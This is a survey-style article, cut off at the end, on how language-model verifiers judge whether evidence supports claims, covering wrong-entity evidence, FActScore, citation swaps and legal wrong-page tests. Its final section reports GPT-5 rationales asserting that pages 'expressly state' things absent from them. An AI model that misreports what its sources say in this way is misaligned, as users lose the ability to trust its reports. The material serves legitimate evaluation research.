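# Language-model verifiers that accept irrelevant evidence, and what training on hard negatives changes

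## What a verifier checks and how its errors are counted

A verifier, which many papers call a judge, is a language model that takes a claim and a piece of evidence and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. Developers use verifiers to check citations in AI-written answers, to fact-check public statements, and to supply the reward signal when they train other models. These uses involve far too much text for people to check by hand. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the summaries that Google shows above its search results into 98,020 single claims and used a language model to compare each one with the pages cited for it. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support, though the figure could fall to roughly 5.3% if the social-media pages that the study did not collect supported the claims that cite them.

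Figures like these depend on the verifier, and verifiers often accept evidence that is about the wrong person, court case or quantity, or that is on topic but doesn't establish the claim. One remedy is to train them on hard negatives, which are examples whose evidence closely resembles real support but isn't. Such training might make a verifier better at recognizing support, or it might only make it reject more evidence, whether or not that evidence supports the claim. Determining which has happened requires a fixed definition of support and a separate count for each kind of error.

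### A verdict on a claim and its evidence

A verifier takes a claim and a piece of evidence and returns a verdict. In the simplest scheme, the verdict is either "supported" or "not supported", and a claim is supported if the evidence alone is enough to establish all of it. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which deals with citations in scientific papers, defines the task for one citation marker at a time. The input is the claim, the marker and the sentences of the cited paper, so a sentence that cites two papers requires two separate checks.

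A verifier judges a claim together with its evidence, and a true claim can come with evidence that does not support it. Even if the invented claim "The chemist Anna Lindqvist was born in Bergen" were true, for example, the evidence paired with it might not support it.

| Evidence | Relation to the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna Lindqvist, the chemist, was born in Bergen in 1975." | Right person, states the point | Supported |
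| "Anna Lindqvist, the nineteenth-century painter, was born in Bergen." | A namesake | Not supported |
| "The chemist Anna Lindqvist took her doctorate in Bergen and has taught there since." | Right person, silent on the point | Not supported |
| "The bridge reopened in May after two years of repairs." | Unrelated | Not supported |

The claim is true in every row. The passage about the painter is wrong-entity evidence, meaning that it would support the claim if it were about the same woman. The passage about the doctorate has topical relevance, meaning that it is about the subject of the claim. A reader might reasonably guess from it that Lindqvist grew up in the city, but it does not support the claim. The passage about the bridge is an easy negative, since nothing in it resembles the claim.

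Language models can also confuse "true" with "supported by this text" because of what they learned in training. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) took a random sample of 150 inconsistencies that each tested model had failed to detect and sorted them by hand. Some were additions that were factually correct but absent from the source text. The analysis suggests that the models missed them because the additions agreed with what the models had already learned. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found a different cause of error in a one-billion-parameter verifier it trained, which accepted some claims because they shared words with the document.

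Many datasets divide "not supported" into two labels, "refuted" and "not enough information" (NEI). Evidence refutes a claim if it establishes that the claim is false, as a passage giving Lindqvist's birthplace as Trondheim would. Evidence that neither establishes nor refutes the claim is labeled NEI, as the passages about the painter, the doctorate and the bridge would be. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses "supported", "refuted" and NEI for claims from FEVER, a dataset built on Wikipedia, and has a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

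The division is worth keeping because verifiers are much more likely to accept a claim the source doesn't mention than one it contradicts. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven language models on claims about court decisions. The models recognised 97.8% of the supported claims. They wrongly called 4.3% of the refuted claims supported, and 15.4% of the claims that did not appear in the decision. A two-way scheme would have merged the last two groups and hidden the difference.

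Finer labels are less reliable. *GANDR* (2026), a system for auditing generated legal answers, labels each claim as supported, partial, unsupported or miscited. The system and the human annotators often agreed that a claim was under-supported but disagreed on the label, and their exact agreement was only 45.8%.

Partial support is harder to classify because papers draw the line in different places. *Understanding before verifying* grades a claim that goes beyond its source as a minor error. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* classes some verifier errors as "overcautiousness", including rejections of claims whose parts are mostly supported. Some of those rejections would be correct under the strict definition. Xu and colleagues label vague support separately but count it as consistent with the source. One of their examples is a claim that the 2026 Oscars would end around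 10:30 p.m. One source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave only the usual length of the show. If vague claims counted as unsupported, the 11.0% would become 15.4%.

### Topical relevance in two judge prompts

Developers partly decide how much topical relevance should count when they write a verifier's instructions, and two published prompts give opposite instructions on this.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for AI research assistants, uses a judge to grade the citations in long answers to scientific questions. The judge receives the answer together with quotations from the cited papers, and sorts the citations for each claim into supporting and non-supporting. Some citations have no quotation, either because the system under test does not provide quotes or because copyright prevents it from accessing the paper's text. In these cases,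 the judge is prompted to count the citation as supporting "if the title indicates that the paper is likely relevant" to the claim. A claim with full support and at least one supporting quote scores 1 point, while a claim that the judge assesses from titles alone scores 0.5.

In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a research agent by reinforcement learning, with a citation check as part of the reward. Their prompt instructs the judge to split the claim into its factual propositions, keeping names, numbers, dates and qualifiers, and to look for direct support for each in the supplied text. A paraphrase with the same meaning counts, but "mere topic overlap or a plausible inference does not". The judge gives 2 if the sources support every proposition, 1 if they support some, and 0 if they support none. In one of the worked examples, the claim that company A launched in 2024 scores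 0 because the source text is only a statement that an article discusses A's products. Under a separate prompt, for pages the agent opens during its research, a title alone provides no support.

Suppose an answer states Anna Lindqvist's birthplace and cites an article called "Anna Lindqvist and the chemists of Bergen", and the judge has only the title. The citation can earn half credit under the AstaBench rule, but it earns nothing under the Dr.Credit rule because the title does not state where she was born.

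The lenient rule has a practical justification, since a zero would penalise systems for copyright limits they do not control. But half credit of this kind measures topical relevance, and mixing it with real support makes a benchmark score harder to interpret. The leniency would probably do more damage in a training reward, because an agent could earn credit by citing anything on the right subject.

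### Two meanings of "false negative"

A verifier can make two kinds of error, and papers differ in how they name them. The "positive" class is whatever a test looks for, and a false negative is a positive case that the test misses. Some papers treat the supported claim or the correct answer as positive, so a false negative is a supported claim or correct answer that the verifier rejects. Others treat the error as positive, because their verifier is meant to catch errors, so a false negative is an error that the verifier accepts.

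*TinyV* (2025) studies verifiers that compare a model's answer with a reference answer, and it defines a false negative as a correct answer that the verifier marks wrong. Of 226,000 responses that one verifier had marked incorrect, two language models both marked 87,000 (38.5%) as correct, and these often differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, a false negative is instead an inconsistency that the model missed. A false negative therefore means that the verifier was too strict in the first paper and too lenient in the second.

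Plainer names remove the ambiguity:

- A **false acceptance** is a verdict of "supported" when the evidence does not support the claim.
- A **false rejection** is a verdict of "not supported" when the evidence does support it.

"Recall" has the same problem, since it means the share of positive cases a verifier finds. *GANDR* reports a recall of 0.875 with partial, unsupported and miscited claims as the positive class, so its tool flagged seven in eight of the claims a human would question. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports a recall of 0.25 for strict verifiers, but with supported claims as the positive class, so those verifiers wrongly rejected three in four supported claims. That figure does not measure how many unsupported claims they caught.

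### Recall, false rejections and the threshold

Two rates are needed, and are enough, to describe a verifier's behaviour at a given setting. Recall on unsupported claims is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. The false-rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. In an invented example, a verifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. It flags 40 of the unsupported claims and 45 of the 900 supported ones, so its recall is 40% and its false-rejection rate is 5%.

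| | Verifier accepts | Verifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsupported claims | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Recall on unsupported claims is 40% and the false-rejection rate is 5%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (855 + 40) / 1,000, or 89.5%. A verifier that accepted every claim would score higher, at 90%. Of the 915 accepted claims, 60, or 6.6%, are unsupported. Without a verifier, the share would be 10%, so checking reduces it by about a third.

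Accuracy also changes with the mix of claims. In the FEVER sample of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 33 of the 100 claims are supported, so a verifier that accepted every claim would be right 33% of the time on the two-way verdict. Recall and the false-rejection rate do not change just because the mix does, since each is calculated within one group of claims.

Plain accuracy is nevertheless a common headline figure. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small language models at judging whether answers to test questions were correct, and the best reached 89.55% accuracy. Its experiments with altered instructions show that opposite failures can lower accuracy by similar amounts. An instruction to be lenient lowered one model's accuracy from 86.79% to 76.59%, apparently because the model began to accept wrong answers. An instruction to be strict lowered another's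 from 87.61% to 75.70%, which Laddha and colleagues attribute to the model second-guessing correct answers.

Many verifiers can be made stricter or more lenient without changing the prompt. The model scores how well the evidence seems to support the claim, and the verifier accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall on unsupported claims (vertical axis) against the false-rejection rate (horizontal axis), with one point for each threshold. The invented verifier is the point with a 5% false-rejection rate and 40% recall.

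Changing the threshold only moves a verifier along its curve. Better discrimination between supported and unsupported claims raises the curve, so the verifier catches more unsupported claims at the same rate of false rejections. The area under the curve measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a lower support score than a randomly chosen supported one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

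A verifier can have a high area under the curve and still make many errors at its chosen threshold. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a verifier on 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 overlapped a passage that human annotators had marked as unsupported. The area under the curve was 0.881. At the chosen threshold, the verifier flagged 1,035 of those 1,206 claims, a recall of 85.8%, but it also flagged 1,549 of the other 5,715, a false-rejection rate of 27.1%. About 60% of its flags were therefore false alarms. Its accuracy works out to 75.1%, below the 82.6% that accepting every claim would score. However, only 3.9% of the claims it accepted were unsupported, compared with 17.4% of the whole set. Claims were matched to annotations approximately, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution. Whether the verifier is worth using at this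 threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which in this system means sending a sound claim off for repair.

The threshold matters just as much when a verifier measures another system's errors. On the same set of AI-written outputs, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* found an unsupported rate of about 3% with a lenient verifier and 14–18% with a strict one, and much of the increase came from false rejections. One verifier also accepted 60 to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

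The AI Overviews figure has a similar problem with false acceptances. Xu and colleagues had two people recheck 100 of the verifier's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and they agreed with 98. In the other two, the verifier's label overstated the support for the claim. But only 40 of the 100 verdicts were acceptances, and a sample that small can't rule out several thousand unsupported claims among the 87,204 that the verifier accepted.

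## Evidence about the wrong entity

Evidence about the wrong entity, such as a namesake's date of death or a share price for the following year, can lead a verifier to accept a claim it should reject. Researchers first measured this closely in AI-written biographies, where a popular fact-checking method gave perfect scores to paragraphs that combined the lives of different people.

### How FActScore checks a biography

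Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a measure of how much of a long text a trusted source supports. A single verdict per text would hide a lot, since even single sentences often mix supported and unsupported information. In their tests, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. FActScore therefore checks much smaller units, in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into "atomic facts", which are short sentences that each carry one piece of information.
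2. For each atomic fact, a retrieval system finds relevant passages in the trusted source, usually Wikipedia.
3. A verifier reads the passages and the fact, and answers whether the fact is true or false.
4. The score is the share of atomic facts that the verifier accepts.

For a text y with a list of atomic facts A and a trusted source C, the formula is:

FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C], summed over every fact a in A

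Here |A| is the number of facts, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model's score is the average over all its texts, excluding refusals. Human fact-checkers who applied this definition to biographies gave ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Splitting a text into separate facts makes each check simpler, but it also removes the paragraph around each fact, which is sometimes the only indication of who the fact is about.

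### Two men named Dick Hanley

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked the model Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages about two men of that name, a swimmer and an American football coach. The model combined them into one life story, with the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the coach's death year, 1970. A reader would conclude that one man died in his thirties. But every atomic fact in the biography appears on one of the two pages, so its FActScore is 100%.

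This error occurs because the verifier's input doesn't identify which person the fact is about. The atomic fact "Dick Hanley passed away on December 16, 1970" is correct if it comes from a biography of the coach and wrong if it comes from a biography of the swimmer. The verifier receives the same sentence and the same source in both cases, so a consistent verifier will return the same verdict for both and be wrong about one. A more capable model would do no better with the same input.

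When Min and colleagues automated their measure, they retrieved passages only from the page of the person the biography was meant to describe, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. With that restriction, the Hanley paragraph would lose points for every fact that appears only on the other man's page. But the restriction requires someone to have already picked the right page, which Min and colleagues could do because they began with a list of 183 known people and their Wikipedia pages. A user who types in a name that several people share has not picked a page, and the formula itself allows any page in the source to support any fact.

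Chiang and Lee tested how often models mix people up, using 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia. On average, each name was shared by 4.6 people or other entities. They gave several models the five passages that best matched each name and asked for a biography based only on those passages. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models had enough information to tell the people apart.

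### Checking all the facts against one person's page

Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, keeps the atomic facts but adds two steps before the checking:

1. Group the facts by the individual they seem to describe. Two facts belong together if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they are about the same person.
2. Link each group to one entity in the source, and check every fact in the group against that entity's page alone.

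If A₁, A₂ and so on are the groups, and Cᵢ is the page linked to group Aᵢ, then:

D-FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ Σ 1[a is supported by Cᵢ], where the inner sum runs over every fact a in Aᵢ

The automatic version links a group to whichever page supports the largest share of its facts. Suppose a ten-fact paragraph reads like one man's biography, but six facts are true only of the coach, three only of the swimmer, and one of both. Its FActScore is 10/10. The coach's page supports seven of the facts, so the D-FActScore is 7/10. In a real case from the study, a biography of the historian John Hemming included details about two other men of that name, and its score fell from 100% to 71%.

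A text can mention several people who share a name without penalty if it keeps them apart. One paragraph clearly distinguished two men called Joseph F. Smith, a church president and a congressman. Its facts formed two groups, and it scored 87% on both measures.

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
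|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama loses 16.4 points and drops below Tulu, which it beats by 2.9 points on FActScore but trails by 4.8 on D-FActScore. A developer who relied on FActScore would therefore have picked the model that misleads readers more. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, so its individual facts were sound, whereas Tulu copied less but was better at separating the people.

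The automatic version ranks the three models in the same order but misses much of the problem. It gives Llama a D-FActScore of 86.4%, so the gap between Llama's two scores is only 8.9 points. The human figures are also somewhat uncertain, because annotators who labeled the same paragraphs agreed on 74% to 85% of the facts, depending on the model.

D-FActScore can also miss that a biography is about the wrong person, because it links each group to the page that fits the text best, which may not be the page the user had in mind. A biography entirely about the swimmer can score 100% even if the question was about the coach. This is reasonable when the prompt is only a name, but the measure would need another check if the prompt specified which man.

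### Writing the identity into the claim

Another fix is to rewrite the claim so that a verifier can still judge it alone. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) add just enough detail to an atomic fact to identify its subject. "Ann Jansson won a medal" becomes a claim about Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer. They first prompt a language model to check, using its stored knowledge, whether several people share the name and, if so, what kind of detail would distinguish them. The model then adds that detail from the original text.

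They tested this on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies, checking each claim against the pages of all the people who shared the name. When the claims were bare atomic facts, the verifier correctly rejected only 22.4% of the unsupported ones. Adding the identifying detail raised this figure to 38.8%, so the verifier still accepted about six in ten unsupported claims even when they specified the person. Accuracy on supported claims also rose, from 77.5% to 81.5%, so the verifier had not just become stricter. The test is hard because a false acceptance on any of the namesakes' pages counts as an error. The reported rates also imply that only about 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported.

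Adding more detail also has a drawback, because the evidence must then support more. If the claim describes Jansson as the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF, a page that mentions her medal but not her birthday no longer fully supports it. The verifier would be correct to reject the rewritten claim, even though the page supports what the original sentence meant. In a separate experiment with two simpler rewriting methods, Gunjal and Durrett found that 1.7% of claims under one method and 9.6% under the other contained unnecessary added details that could cause such rejections.

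### The right number in the wrong cell

Financial reports have the same problem with numbers. A figure such as 191 can appear in several cells of one table, for different years, companies or line items. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verifier detects citations that point to the right number in the wrong role, such as the wrong company, period or accounting line.

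The study began with ordinary outputs from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered 96 questions about financial reports twice each, giving 192 records. Each record contained two numbers, a citation and a quotation for each, and one arithmetic operation, which a program carried out. The result matched the answer key in 170 records. A review of the cited cells and passages found that 153 records had support for both numbers in the roles the question required, 37 did not, and two were unclear. In 27 records, the answer matched the key but the citations did not support it, even though the right evidence was elsewhere in the excerpt. The review was not blinded, and independent human confirmation of its labels is incomplete.

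The verifier was Jev, a typed decision model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes this kind of model as one that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. TypeSafe states that Jev is not a large language model, but it does the same job as the other verifiers here. In this study, Jev estimated the probability that the cited evidence supported the numbers in their roles, and a record passed if that probability reached a threshold, usually 0.8.

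Xu, Su and colleagues compared Jev with two simple rules that involve no AI. The literal rule requires the quotation and the number to match the text at the cited place. The number rule requires only that the number, with its sign, appear at the cited place. All the methods in the table also require a computed result and matching units.

| Method | Accepted, of 192 | Supported | Unsupported | Unclear |
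|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal rule | 122 | 120 | 2 | 0 |
| Number rule | 154 | 151 | 2 | 1 |
| Jev, threshold 0.5 | 159 | 152 | 6 | 1 |
| Jev, threshold 0.8 | 146 | 145 | 1 | 0 |

Literal matching rejects all 27 records with right answers and unsupported citations, but it also rejects 33 supported records. The number rule accepts 31 of those 33, so nearly all the false rejections came from quotations that did not match the source exactly, although the right number was at the cited place. The number rule also rejects all 27 unsupported records, which suggests that most of them were crude errors, with citations to places where the number did not appear at all. A text match can catch such errors without any understanding of what the number means.

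Jev also rejected all 27 at the 0.8 threshold, though the highest-scoring one reached 0.79. Its area under the curve on these records was 0.986. Jev accepted 142 records that had both a correct answer and proper support, and the number rule did about as well, accepting 141. The natural records could not show whether Jev recognizes roles, because so few of them required it to.

The researchers therefore built pairs of records that differed only in one citation. One record kept the original citation, and the other cited a different cell containing the same number. For example, one question asked how Intel's cumulative return compared with a technology index in 2010, and the original record divided Intel's 157 by the index's 191. The index was also at 191 in 2011, so the altered record cited the 2011 cell. Both records had the same arithmetic and answer, and both passed the number rule, but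 the altered one cited evidence about the wrong year.

The study included some harmless swaps as controls. A company's closing balance for one year can be the same amount as its opening balance for the next. In another pair, a table listed 102,400 shares under both total purchases and purchases in an announced program, and the surrounding text showed that these were the same shares. A good verifier should accept this swap but reject the Intel one.

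Jev accepted four of the six swaps that cited a wrong role, some with probabilities near 0.95, and rejected two of the six harmless swaps. It had the complete table, including the headings, in every case. The researchers then retested four wrong-role swaps and two harmless ones with the relevant column heading repeated next to each citation. Jev rejected all four wrong-role swaps, which it had accepted without the repeated heading, but the average scores of the two harmless swaps also fell to 0.785, just below the threshold.

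These samples are tiny, and the researchers chose the retested cases after seeing Jev's earlier results. A follow-up used 36 new pages, and an outside reviewer labeled the pairs. Only the original citation was supported in 15 pairs, both were in 19, and neither was in two.

| Result at threshold 0.8 | Original display | Column heading repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-role citations accepted, in the 15 pairs | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
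| Original citations rejected, in the same 15 pairs | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Supported citations rejected, in all pairs | 25 of 53 | 24 of 53 |

Jev now caught most of the wrong-role citations, but it also rejected nearly half of the supported ones. It accepted the right citation and rejected the wrong one in only 8 of the 15 pairs. With the heading repeated, it did so in 9, but the two citations in the additional pair may be equivalent. Repeating the heading also increased the number of pairs in which the right citation scored higher than the wrong one from 11 to 14, so the clearer display may have improved discrimination in a way that the results at the fixed threshold mostly didn't show.

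### Explicit entity checks

If verifiers don't reliably notice whom or what the evidence is about, a developer can make that a separate check, most simply by adding an instruction. The judge's prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs the model to match the entity, attribute, event, period and scope first. A passage about a different thing with the same name counts as irrelevant, so it can neither support nor refute the claim. The prompt also covers cases like the Intel swap, since a measurement for another year may leave a claim about this year unresolved.

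Developers can also do part of the check by comparing fields. *FinGround* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, extracts the value, unit, period and entity from each numerical claim and looks for an exact match among the table cells. This kind of check should catch the Intel swap, because 2010 and 2011 are different periods. For the same reason, it could also reject an opening balance that equals the previous year's closing balance.

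Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a more elaborate check for answers that a model writes from retrieved passages. Their method, EAEV, works as follows:

1. It extracts the names, numbers and noun phrases from the answer, and selects the most relevant piece of evidence for each.
2. It gives each mention three scores. Identity measures how well the mention's wording matches the evidence, and is 1 if the exact string appears there. Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of their meanings. Consistency is the number of figures the two have in common, divided by the number of different figures in both together.
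3. It combines the scores with weights that depend on the type of mention, and subtracts a penalty if simple patterns detect a contradiction, such as a mismatched date.
4. It recalculates the support after small changes to the evidence, such as removing the strongest passage or stripping out punctuation. Support that collapses counts as fragile.
5. It pools the scores of all mentions of the same entity, and uses the results to label training data. A language model then learns to copy an answer and put tags around the unsupported entities.

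Without the contradiction penalty, the support score for a mention is:

support = w₁ × identity + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × (consistency + bonus)

The bonus applies if the evidence contains key terms from the user's question. The default weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for names, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 for numbers.

The trained models were better than 11 other methods at identifying answers with unsupported content. Averaged over three datasets, their area under the curve was between 0.796 and 0.876, depending on which of three language models Jia and colleagues trained. The best competing method scored between 0.770 and 0.842. The trained models were weaker at identifying the particular entities that lacked support, which is the method's main purpose. On one of the datasets, RAGTruth, the area under the curve was between 0.770 and 0.783 for entities and between 0.817 and 0.879 for whole answers.

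This method probably wouldn't solve the Dick Hanley problem. The identity score measures whether the name appears in the evidence, and "Dick Hanley" appears on both men's pages. The pooling step treats mentions as the same entity if their text matches after ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles, so it would merge the two men just as the biography did. The small changes to the evidence, such as removing punctuation, don't help either, because they don't change which man a passage is about. The contradiction patterns might catch some conflicting dates, and the trained model might learn more than its labels contain, but none of the three datasets isolates namesakes or swapped cells. When Jia and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the identity score lowered the average area under the curve the least, from 0.876 to 0.851.

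The stability test may also cause false rejections. It removes the strongest passage to check whether the support depends on a single source, but one passage is often the only evidence available and can be enough to establish the claim.

A further limit is that EAEV can tag only entities, even when the error is in a comparison. In one example from the paper, the question is whether Masherbrum or Khunyang Chhish is taller, and the passages give their heights as 7,821 and 7,823 metres. The answer reports both heights correctly but calls Masherbrum taller. EAEV flags the answer by tagging "Masherbrum" and "7821 m" as unsupported, although the passages state that height for that mountain.

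### When the evidence is about the right entity

Even a perfect entity check would not show that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the invented passage about Anna Lindqvist's doctorate names the right person and city for the claim that she was born in Bergen. EAEV would give "Anna Lindqvist" and "Bergen" identity scores of 1, and it would apply no penalty because no date or number conflicts. But the passage does not support the relation "was born in", which an entity check does not test. Better matching of names, periods or companies can't fix this. Nor can the entity swaps that researchers use to test verifiers on legal claims or to create negative training examples, if those are the only errors a verifier learns to recognize.

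In the original FActScore experiments, Min and colleagues retrieved passages only from the intended person's page, so none came from namesakes' pages. Even so, most of ChatGPT's errors as a verifier were false acceptances. In a sample of 30 errors, 70% involved retrieved passages that contained no direct evidence about the fact. Another verifier accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although his page describes him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute that mistake to the nationality the model associated with his name.

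## Legal citations that name the right case and the wrong page

Many legal citations name a page as well as a case, so they are useful for testing whether a verifier can tell support from topical relevance. In the citation "*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322", the opinion starts on page 309 of volume 217 of a published series, and the lawyer is relying on page 322. Changing 322 to another page of the same opinion keeps the parties, the dispute and the area of law the same, but usually removes the evidence for the lawyer's point.

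Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, made changes of this kind to real citations and tested 14 configurations of language models on them. The practical worry goes back to 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two attorneys for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. A database search will usually catch an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to notice that it doesn't support the point.

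### Three ways to spoil a citation

About 2,000 of the citations came from CLERC, a collection of court opinions, and about 750 came from BriefMe, a collection of legal briefs. Verma kept only citations that lawyers and judges offered as direct support for a legal point, and left out those that only trace a case's history or give background. A language model did this sorting, and its labels matched legal experts' labels on 83% of a sample of about 80 citations.

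For each citation, the verifier receives the surrounding paragraph, with the citation tagged, and text from the cited case. If the citation names a page or range of pages, the verifier gets only those pages. Otherwise it gets the whole document. It answers yes or no to whether the citation is "on point", meaning that the text supports the claim, and gives a short rationale. The standard prompt already contains the advice that ambiguous or indirect references generally aren't on point.

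Verma treated the original citations as supported and created unsupported ones in three ways:

- Another case: a citation from an unrelated document replaces the original.
- Another case from the same document: the replacement comes from earlier paragraphs of the same opinion, so it shares much of the legal context. BriefMe doesn't include the earlier paragraphs, so this change was possible only for opinions.
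- Another page of the same case: "500 U.S. at 105" becomes "500 U.S. at 112", for example.

The wrong-page test on briefs is fairly small. Only 145 of the case citations in BriefMe name a page, and the reported percentages suggest that the test used about 100 of them, so a difference of a few percentage points amounts to only a few citations.

### Whether the changed pages really lack support

A citation with a changed page number could still lead to a page that supports the point, because a court may state a rule on one page and restate it a few pages later when applying it. A verifier that accepted a citation to the later page would be right, but the test would count this as a false acceptance.

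Verma asked three legal analysts to label 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected labels. On average, they agreed with those labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, although individual analysts ranged from 70% to 96%. This is weak evidence about changed pages because the samples also included unaltered citations and other kinds of changes, and because the analysts received the whole cited document, while the models saw only the page.

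For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose 12% of the changed pages in opinions do support the point, in line with the analysts' average disagreement, and the models rightly accept all of them. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning flagged 59.8% of the changed pages, so it would have caught 68% of the pages that don't support the point (59.8 / 88). If the share were 23%, the disagreement rate of the analyst who differed most on opinions, it would have caught about 77%. One of the best configurations would still miss roughly a quarter to a third of the pages that don't support the point.

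Most of the wrong-page examples quote the cited case verbatim. In 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page. A page without those words is not evidence for the quotation, so most of these acceptances were probably real errors.

### How many wrong pages the models caught

All 14 configurations caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case, and several caught nearly all of them. The harder changes gave very different results. All figures in the table are percentages, and "caught" is the share of altered citations that the verifier flagged.

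| Model | Opinions: case from same document caught | Opinions: wrong page caught | Opinions: false rejections | Briefs: wrong page caught | Briefs: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.6 | 38.4 | 11.2 | 51.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.3 | 42.0 | 20.0 | 59.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8 | 59.5 | 43.7 | 71.8 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
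| GPT-5-mini | 74.6 | 43.6 | 9.8 | 59.0 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 68.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.2 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 74.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 58.3 | 11.9 | 82.7 | 16.3 |
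| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |

On opinions, GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong pages, 60.6%, but it also rejected 34.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 36.5% of wrong pages and rejected 4.1% of valid citations. If 50 of 1,000 citations with page numbers named the wrong page, Opus 4.6 would find 18 of the 50 at these rates and flag 39 valid citations, while GPT-4o would find 30 and flag 332. A lawyer might prefer Opus 4.6, even though it misses more wrong pages.

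Part of this difference is in threshold, since Opus 4.6 seems to accept citations on less apparent support than GPT-4o does. But the models also differ in how well they distinguish wrong pages from valid citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught almost as many wrong pages in opinions as GPT-4o and made about a third as many false rejections. GPT-4o-mini flagged 59.5% of wrong pages and 43.7% of valid citations, so a flag from it is only weak evidence that a page is wrong.

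The trade-off may be worse than the table suggests. The false-rejection rates appear to cover all valid citations, including the many that name no page and came with the whole document. Support is probably harder to recognize from a single page, and if so, the models reject valid page citations more often than these averages indicate.

Extended reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers, raised GPT-5.4's recall on wrong pages from 48.5% to 59.8% in opinions and from 64.0% to 82.0% in briefs, while its false rejections fell slightly. A stricter threshold would have increased false rejections, so reasoning seems to have made the model better at telling right pages from wrong ones. It still missed about 40% of the wrong pages in opinions.

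Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by a wide margin, but GPT-5.4 without reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5 and rejected valid citations in opinions more often. Every configuration scored 12 to 26 points higher on briefs than on opinions. Verma suggests, but did not test, that briefs may state narrower points, which would make a wrong page easier to spot.

Verma also tried replacing citations with cases that the original case discusses only to criticize or to distinguish, meaning to explain why they don't apply. These sets had only 17 to 37 citations each. Verma suggests that such replacements may be harder to detect than wrong pages, but the recall figures suggest the opposite. With the standard prompt, the models caught between 68% and 100% of them. Valid citations were more of a problem, and GPT-4o rejected 74% of the valid ones in the set of distinguished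 cases.

### Support that GPT-5 claimed to have read

Verma examined the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 had accepted. In roughly two-thirds of the rationales, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there.

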